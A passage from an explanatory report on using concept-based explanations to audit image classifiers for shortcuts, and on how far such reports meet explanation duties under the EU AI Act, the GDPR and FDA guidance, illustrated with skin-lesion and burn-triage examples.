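The rule for bias concepts may also flag concepts that can't help a classifier tell classes apart. It counts a context concept as a bias if the concept's average activation in a class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for that class's other context concepts. A shortcut depends on differences between classes, which this rule doesn't measure. For example, ordinary skin appears in nearly every photograph of a lesion, so the rule might flag it for both "melanoma" and "other". An auditor should therefore also compare how common each flagged concept is in the two classes.

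Putting both kinds of finding together gives four cases:

| Concept goes with the label in the training data | Adding it changes the output | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the classifier learned a shortcut from the data | fix the data, retrain and repeat the audit |
| yes | no | the data have a bias that this classifier doesn't use | warn others who train on the data |
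| no | yes | the dependence comes from earlier training or a similar-looking feature | look for the source and limit the classifier's use until it is fixed |
| no | no | the flag was probably false | record it and check the probe images |

The last case occurred in ICON's tests, where a linear probe flagged the microscope lens in the clean skin classifier.

### Recording the decision

For each flag, the auditor should record the concept's rank and score, the tests with their expected and actual results, the decision, who made it, and the size of effect they considered acceptable. For red skin, the auditor might write that removing units failed, that retraining greatly reduced the effect of a tint, and that the clinic may use only the retrained version.

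The record applies to one version of the classifier. Retraining may remove one shortcut and introduce another, so the auditor has to recompute the report and rerun the tests.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

An audit that starts from a list of suspected shortcuts may miss others. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with shortcuts they had planted. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case, one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

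They first confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcuts by adding a shortcut to images that had none and that the classifier assigned to another class. A classifier counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class. For a normal classifier, fewer than 10% could switch, for every class and every shortcut.

The researchers then compared TCAV scores for the two kinds of classifier. When the concept list included the tag or the stripes, the scores revealed that the classifier relied on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even when it was on the list. When the list contained only legitimate concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between the classifiers for any of the three shortcuts. For instance, the scores for bone features did not reveal that a classifier was using a hospital tag. Such a test can miss small differences,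 especially with a short list, but an auditor reading the list would presumably miss them too.

TCAV did have one advantage. It didn't wrongly indicate that the normal classifiers relied on the shortcuts, whereas heatmaps often highlighted a tag the classifier wasn't using.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, usually with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

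| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the classifier that used a shortcut, and only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective for detecting shortcuts that users don't already suspect.

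The ratings are slightly more favourable to TCAV than this conclusion suggests. TCAV users rated the shortcut classifier one point below the normal one in both conditions. The warning lowered their ratings of both classifiers by one point, so the rejection may partly reflect general suspicion. But a median of 3 on a five-point scale wouldn't stop anyone from deploying a classifier, so the practical conclusion still seems right.

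*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to measure how effective they are that applies to all types of explanation. However, even if the explanations for a normal classifier and a shortcut classifier differ measurably, an auditor usually has no normal copy of the classifier for comparison.

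One way to look beyond the list is to inspect units that contribute to a class but match no listed concept. Dreyer and colleagues did this for "ox" and found the palm trees, the Indian people and a watermark. They had no complete list of the classifier's shortcuts, so we don't know how many they missed.

An auditor can also use an image generator to find small, realistic changes to a real image that make the classifier switch to another label. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* describes such altered images for eye scans. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, apply the idea to classifiers of tissue images.

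An auditor of the skin classifier could show dermatologists pairs of pictures, one that the classifier labels "melanoma" and one that it labels "other", and ask them to describe the differences. It would be reassuring if they often mentioned darker pigment. If they often mentioned the colour of the surrounding skin, the auditor would have found a possible problem without having to list it in advance.

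This still depends on the generator and the doctors. A generator that has learned to associate rulers with melanomas might add a ruler that the classifier doesn't need. Doctors may also overlook a slight blur or have no word for what they see. The auditor should therefore test these flags like any others.

### How much people can take in

A report that covers every suspicious concept may be too long to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by showing 125 people recruited online ten photographs of scenes each and asking them to work out which of four classes a classifier had chosen for each photograph. Some participants had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and had to mark which concepts were in the picture. Others saw ten example images for each class instead.

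| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the concepts that people marked led to the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

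Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on a separate preference question, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts. Recognition was worse with 16 concepts than with 8, while the share of correct classes hardly changed. So 32 is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the study didn't find how many concepts are too many for people to handle.

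Concepts also had little advantage over example images. The difference between 8 concepts and example images was 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 7 points if the four groups were about equal in size.

The task differs from an audit, where a person reads a finished ranking instead of checking every concept in a photograph. Most participants also had little experience with machine learning. For an audit, a short main list seems sensible, but the report should print every concept the auditor marked as invalid, whatever its rank, because a cutoff at the top ten could hide a ruler ranked eleventh.

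People also have to recognise each concept, which is especially difficult when a method discovers the concepts itself. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) cut images along the outlines of objects, whereas an earlier method produced blocky regions that often don't match any object. They report, based partly on studies with people, that the resulting concepts are easier to understand than those of existing methods. Their method also measures completeness, the extent to which the concepts account for the classifier's prediction. In one example, completeness was 0.66, so the concepts left a substantial part of the prediction unexplained. An auditor needs this number too, because a report can leave out the shortcut even when people understand every concept in it.

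Dreyer and colleagues tried to predict which units people would find clear. Their clarity score is the average similarity between the image crops that most activate a unit. In studies with more than 218 participants, this score and similar measures correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements. An auditor could use clarity scores to decide which unlabelled units to inspect first. But this would put confusing units last, which may be the ones that hide an unexpected shortcut.

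### Replacing human readers with models

Studies with people are slow, so *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge explanations instead. It used concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first score a set of named concepts and then compute the label from those scores. People saw an image, its correct class and the explanations from two such classifiers, and chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons.

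People often disagreed. All three gave the same answer in only 31.4% of comparisons, and no answer had a majority in 12.1%.

The automatic judge is a group of five models that can read both images and text. Each gives every explanation a score from 1 to 9, and the explanation with the higher total wins. The results were:

| Comparisons | Agreement with people | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| people preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
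| the same, with all three people agreeing | 83.3% | 50% |
| including ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |

The group agrees with people more often than chance, but it would be a poor substitute for them for judging a single important case. The 70.7% is probably slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues chose this group and scale as the best of 21 options, then reported the agreement on the same human judgements.

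The advantage of using five models is not entirely clear. The best single model agreed with people in 63.3% of comparisons without ties, but when ties counted, it did slightly better than the group, at 57.5%. A single model probably gives two explanations the same score fairly often, which is always wrong when people prefer one of them, and adding five scores makes such ties rarer.

When a model compared two explanations directly, swapping their order changed its choice in 17.2% to 33.2% of comparisons, depending on the model. An auditor who uses models this way should at least run each comparison in both orders.

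The bigger problem for an audit is that the judges, like the people, see only the image and the explanation. An accurate report that names a shortcut can therefore score lower than an incorrect one that names medical signs, as with the benchmark for tissue-slide classifiers. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a high ranking doesn't prove an explanation is faithful. The scores can help an auditor choose a readable format, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the classifier is safe.

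### Who chooses the concepts, the data and the score

A developer who chooses the concept list, the probe images and the score can make a report look favourable. The following safeguards would make this harder:

- **An outside author for the list.** Someone who doesn't work for the developer should write the list of valid and invalid concepts, with advice from specialists such as dermatologists, and date it before anyone computes a report.
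- **Independent probe images.** The auditor should choose the images and include some that the developer has never seen, ideally as a second probe dataset.
- **A fixed score and cutoff.** The auditor should set both in advance, along with the size of effect that would count as a failure, and publish any later changes with reasons.
- **Complete results.** The published record should include every concept, dataset and method that anyone tried, including those that produced no finding. Otherwise, a developer could commission several audits and publish only the best one.
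- **Access to the classifier.** A printed report isn't enough, because the auditor needs to run new images through the classifier and, ideally, examine its activations.
- **A planted shortcut.** The auditor can train a copy of the classifier on images with a known artefact, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and check whether the audit finds it. The person who reads the report shouldn't know what the artefact is. If that person misses it, a clean report on the real classifier means very little.

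## Which legal duties to explain can a concept report help to meet?

A concept report can help to meet several legal duties to explain, but it doesn't fully meet any of them, and none of the rules discussed here requires one. In the EU, the main duties for an image classifier come from the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Each duty is to give an explanation to one of three recipients: the authority or assessor who checks the system, the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), or the person affected by a decision. These recipients need different things. An assessor can ask for test results and rerun the classifier, while a patient affected by a decision usually gets only a letter.

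### Which classifiers the AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the relevant duties in the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by an EU law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or emergency patient triage. A classifier that diagnoses melanoma from photographs would normally be high-risk as a medical device, because Annex I includes the EU law on medical devices.

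In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. Articles 11, 13 and 14, which cover documentation, information for deployers and human oversight, now apply from these dates:

| Why the system is high-risk | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| a product law listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

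The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. They left Articles 13 and 14 unchanged and made only a small change to Article 11.

Medical devices remain in the high-risk group, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* also notes, and only machinery moved out of it. But a melanoma classifier may never have to meet all of these duties, for two reasons. First, the new Article 2(13) allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements, including Articles 11, 13 and 14, where the product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. Second, if a company sells the first unit of a classifier before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly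 changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

It is unclear whether retraining a network on new photographs counts as a significant change of design. This matters a lot for audits because retraining is a common way to remove a shortcut. If it does count, a company could have to choose between fixing its classifier and keeping its exemption.

### What the authority or assessor needs

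Article 11 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that governments designate to assess products) enough information to judge whether the system complies. For a medical device, the provider can include it in the same file as the documentation that medical device law requires.

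Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The items closest to a concept report are:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the key design choices, with the reasons for them
- the main characteristics of the training and test data
- the system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes
- the test procedures and results, with dated and signed test reports
- an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need in order to interpret the outputs

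A concept report probably does little to meet the duty to describe a system's "general logic". The provider can describe the general logic of a ResNet18 without any concepts, by saying that it passes an image through convolutional layers and outputs one number per class. A list of concepts adds some information about what the network has learned, but it doesn't explain the design choices.

The report is more useful for the items on limitations and tests. Suppose a report flags rulers, and the provider pastes rulers into 500 photographs that had none and finds that the classifier's label changes for 8% of them. The provider can document the flag, the test and the result, and an assessor can repeat the test. The ranking alone would be much weaker evidence, because the provider could get a different ranking by using other probe images.

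A provider who includes a concept report should therefore document the concept list, probe dataset, layer and method. Under Article 99(5), a company can be fined for giving a notified body or national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A report that lists only medical signs could be misleading if the provider knows that rulers in the images also change the diagnosis.

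Under the July amendment, small mid-caps as well as small and medium-sized enterprises can now provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. A start-up with a melanoma classifier might therefore submit less detail than a large manufacturer, although the requirements for the classifier are the same.

### What the deployer needs

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider also has to supply instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances that create risks. Where applicable, the instructions have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

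This part of Article 13 applies only "where applicable". appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links it to explainability techniques, on the grounds that they directly provide information relevant to explaining an output. This is a reasonable suggestion for engineers, but it doesn't show that Article 13 requires such techniques. A provider may be able to meet the general requirement with clear output categories, error rates and warnings.

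A sentence like "red skin around the lesion can change the result" is probably more useful to a hospital than a list entry like "red skin 45%". The hospital can act on the sentence, for example by having someone check photographs with inflamed skin. A doctor could easily mistake the percentage for the probability that the skin is red.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 gives the "interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output. This is the closest these articles come to concept reports, but it is only an example and doesn't specify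 a method.

A report for each image could sometimes help with oversight. If a doctor sees "ruler" at the top of the report for a photograph labelled "melanoma", she has a reason to look again. But the report could also make automation bias worse. If it lists "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", she may trust a wrong diagnosis more because the reasons sound medical.

We can't assume that the first effect is larger. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people with concept explanations had to be warned about shortcuts before they clearly rejected a classifier that used one. A provider who wants to rely on concept reports for Article 14 should test whether doctors correct more of the classifier's mistakes with the reports than without them. That test should include cases where the report looks sensible and the label is wrong.

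### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 gives affected people a direct right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements.

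Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it doesn't cover a melanoma classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient with a wrong diagnosis therefore generally can't ask for an explanation under the Act, although a job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system can.

Some medical devices may fall under both annexes, such as a classifier that helps an emergency department decide who to treat first. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge such overlaps and specify that the provider then follows the product law's assessment procedure. This doesn't remove the system from Annex III, so Article 86 should still cover it. The article excludes only point 2 of Annex III, which, according to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, concerns safety components in critical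 digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 86 also seems to be in force already. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The European Commission's *Article 86*, from its online version of the Act as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to the article. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) still lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date for provisions without a date of their own. The unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date in its *Article 86*, although its *Article 13* has the new dates for high-risk duties.

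These sources give the same formal date, but it's doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1, which doesn't apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. One could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so it's already clear which systems it covers. But the exemption for older systems is a further obstacle, because it covers deployers as well as providers and applies to the whole Act except the prohibited practices. A deployer could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to any system already on the market unless its design changes significantly after December 2027. The right seems likely to have little practical effect before then.

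It is also unclear how much the AI system must influence the decision. Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, but Recital 171, an introductory passage that helps with interpretation, uses the narrower phrase "based mainly upon the output". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* prints the two texts together. If the narrower phrase prevails, a deployer could avoid the duty by claiming that the output was just one factor among several. The affected person would find this claim hard to dispute without the explanation.

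### "Meaningful information" under the GDPR

The GDPR's right is older and covers any system that uses personal data, whether or not it is high-risk. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. The right applies at least to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects.

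The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "solely" broadly, although the word appears to exclude most medical classifiers because a doctor makes the diagnosis. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier judgment, SCHUFA, about a company that calculates credit scores for others. Under that judgment, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. A similar argument could apply to a clinic that nearly always follows its classifier, although SCHUFA concerned credit.

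The main ruling on what "meaningful information" requires is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her uncreditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her little except that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. Yet the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

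An Austrian court asked an expert what CK should have received. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation has to let her understand which of her data the company used and how, even if the system is complex.

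The word "actually" matters for concept reports because a report based on association scores can list concepts that the network doesn't use for the decision. If a clinic gave a patient a list of medical signs when a ruler in the image had changed the output, the list would be concise and intelligible but wouldn't describe the principles actually applied. Tests of faithfulness are therefore directly relevant to the legal standard.

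The CJEU also suggested that in a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For an image classifier, that would mean changing something in the photograph and running the classifier again. A concept report can suggest what to change, but its percentages don't show how the change would affect the result.

A company can't withhold an entire explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person gets. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A developer that considers its concept list or probe images secret might therefore have to show them to an authority.

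### How the two rights fit together

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority when both cover a decision. An AlgoSoc opinion piece argues that this may limit Article 86's practical effect. That seems right for fully automated decisions. Article 86 adds more where a person makes the final decision, because it isn't limited to solely automated decisions.

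It's less clear whether the court's standard for the GDPR also applies to Article 86. BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations in Europe, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it does, partly because the two laws use the same wording. The wording is only similar. The GDPR refers to the logic involved in an automated decision, while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's better argument is that both rights are meant to help people exercise other rights. But a deployer could explain a classifier's role in a procedure quite well without explaining much about how the classifier works.

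### Medical devices in the United States

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. The principles call for clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. They define logic as information about how the device reached a result, and explainability as how well a person can understand that information.

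The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is more concrete. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model's inputs and outputs, its training data, its performance in different patient groups and its known limitations. It also includes an example model card, a short summary of these facts for users. Neither document's recommendations are legally binding.

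A concept report could help describe a model's logic, and a confirmed shortcut belongs among the known limitations. Neither would replace evidence of performance, which gets much more attention in the FDA's documents.

A good explanation doesn't exempt an image classifier from regulation. Under US law, some software that supports clinical decisions isn't a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But this exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a melanoma classifier can't qualify however good its explanations are.

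### The duties side by side

| Duty | Recipient | What must be conveyed | What a concept report supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | authority or notified body | general logic, design choices, data, limitations, test results | candidate shortcuts to test and document | design choices, error rates, proof that a concept affects the output |
| AI Act, Article 13 | deployer | how to interpret and use the output, accuracy, known risks | concepts that may call for a warning | accuracy, instructions for use |
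| AI Act, Article 14 | people who oversee the system | capacities, limitations, how to notice and override mistakes | a possible reason to doubt a single output | evidence that it improves oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86 | affected person | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | possible background on one output | how the human decision-maker used the output |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | affected person | procedure and principles actually applied to their data | names for what the network detected in a photograph | proof of use, the effect of a change in the data |
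| FDA recommendations (not binding) | FDA, clinicians, patients | intended use, development, performance, limitations, logic when available | part of the logic | performance in different groups of patients |

### A patient in an emergency department

An invented case shows why reports help affected people least. In 2029, a hospital starts using a new classifier that labels photographs of burns "urgent" or "can wait". A nurse sees the label and decides how soon each patient sees a doctor. One patient waits five hours, her burn gets worse, and she asks for an explanation. Article 86 covers the classifier because it is part of a system for emergency patient triage.

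The hospital first sends her a report on the whole model. Its top concepts are blisters, red skin and charred skin, and bandages rank fifteenth. The report describes the classifier's filters in general, so it would be the same for every patient. It may also mislead her, because a bandage partly covered her burn in the photograph, and a concept that hardly matters on average can decide the result for a single image.

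The hospital then sends a report on her own photograph, with bandage at 60%, red skin at 55% and hand at 40%. This is closer to what she needs, but the scores still don't show that the bandage changed the output. To find out, the hospital runs the classifier on a second photograph, which a doctor took after removing the bandage, and gets "urgent". The second photograph also has different lighting, so the hospital should test a few more photographs before concluding that the bandage made the difference. If the result holds, the hospital has the kind of explanation that the court suggested in CK's case.

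Even this explains only the classifier's output and not the nurse's decision. Consider two possible versions of what happened:

| | Nurse's first judgement | Classifier's output | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | can wait | can wait | can wait |
| Version B | urgent | can wait | can wait |

In version A, the patient would probably have waited just as long without the classifier. In version B, the nurse changed her mind after seeing the output. The report on the photograph is identical in both versions, but the system's role, the first thing Article 86 requires the hospital to explain, is different.

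The hospital can tell the versions apart only if it recorded the nurse's judgement before she saw the output. No method of analysing the network can recover that judgement later. A useful letter to the patient would include the classifier's output, what the nurse thought before and after seeing it, what other information she considered, and that the bandage probably affected the result. Only the last point involves concepts, and the evidence for it comes from the second photograph.

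### Should explanations be fuller, or are they too easy to manipulate?

BEUC wants explanations to go well beyond a short description of the system's role and be detailed enough for people to recognise a possible violation of their rights, for example that the system used biased data or that nobody properly supervised it. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain. BEUC proposes a two-step process in which people request an explanation and can then complain to a market surveillance authority if the explanation suggests a violation.

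A right to complain is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have anything to complain about. Dun & Bradstreet told CK so little that an Austrian court found she couldn't understand how the company had arrived at her score. If it had instead sent her a detailed, plausible but incorrect explanation, she might never have noticed the mistake.

But that example also supports the opposite concern. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations computed after the fact are unsuitable for legal duties like these. Concept-Aware Explainability and TCAV both produce such explanations. People usually ask for an explanation when they are in conflict with the organisation that must provide it. The organisation wants its decision to look justified, and because many methods and settings give different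 explanations of the same decision, it can choose the one that suits it best. The person who receives the explanation cannot tell whether it was chosen this way.

Concept reports are vulnerable to this. When Ramaswamy and colleagues changed only the probe dataset, most of the top concepts for the same classifier changed. A hospital that can choose the dataset, layer, concept list and score could probably find a report in which the bandage isn't near the top. It wouldn't have to falsify anything, and each setting might be defensible on its own.

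The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Much of what BEUC wants is information that an authority can check in records without a computed explanation, such as whether a nurse reviewed the output, which photograph the hospital used and whether the provider tested the system on similar patients. The objection about manipulation applies mainly to BEUC's demand for an account of how the system used the information to reach the outcome.

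For that part, a statement about what would have changed the result is better than a ranking, because an authority with access to the classifier can check it. But the hospital could still choose which changes to mention. Suppose the output would have been "urgent" either without the bandage or with a larger visible blister. The hospital could truthfully mention only the blister, which sounds like a medical reason, and leave out the bandage, which would suggest that the classifier is faulty. To prevent this, an authority could require the hospital to decide, before any complaint arrives, which changes it will test, and to report all the results.
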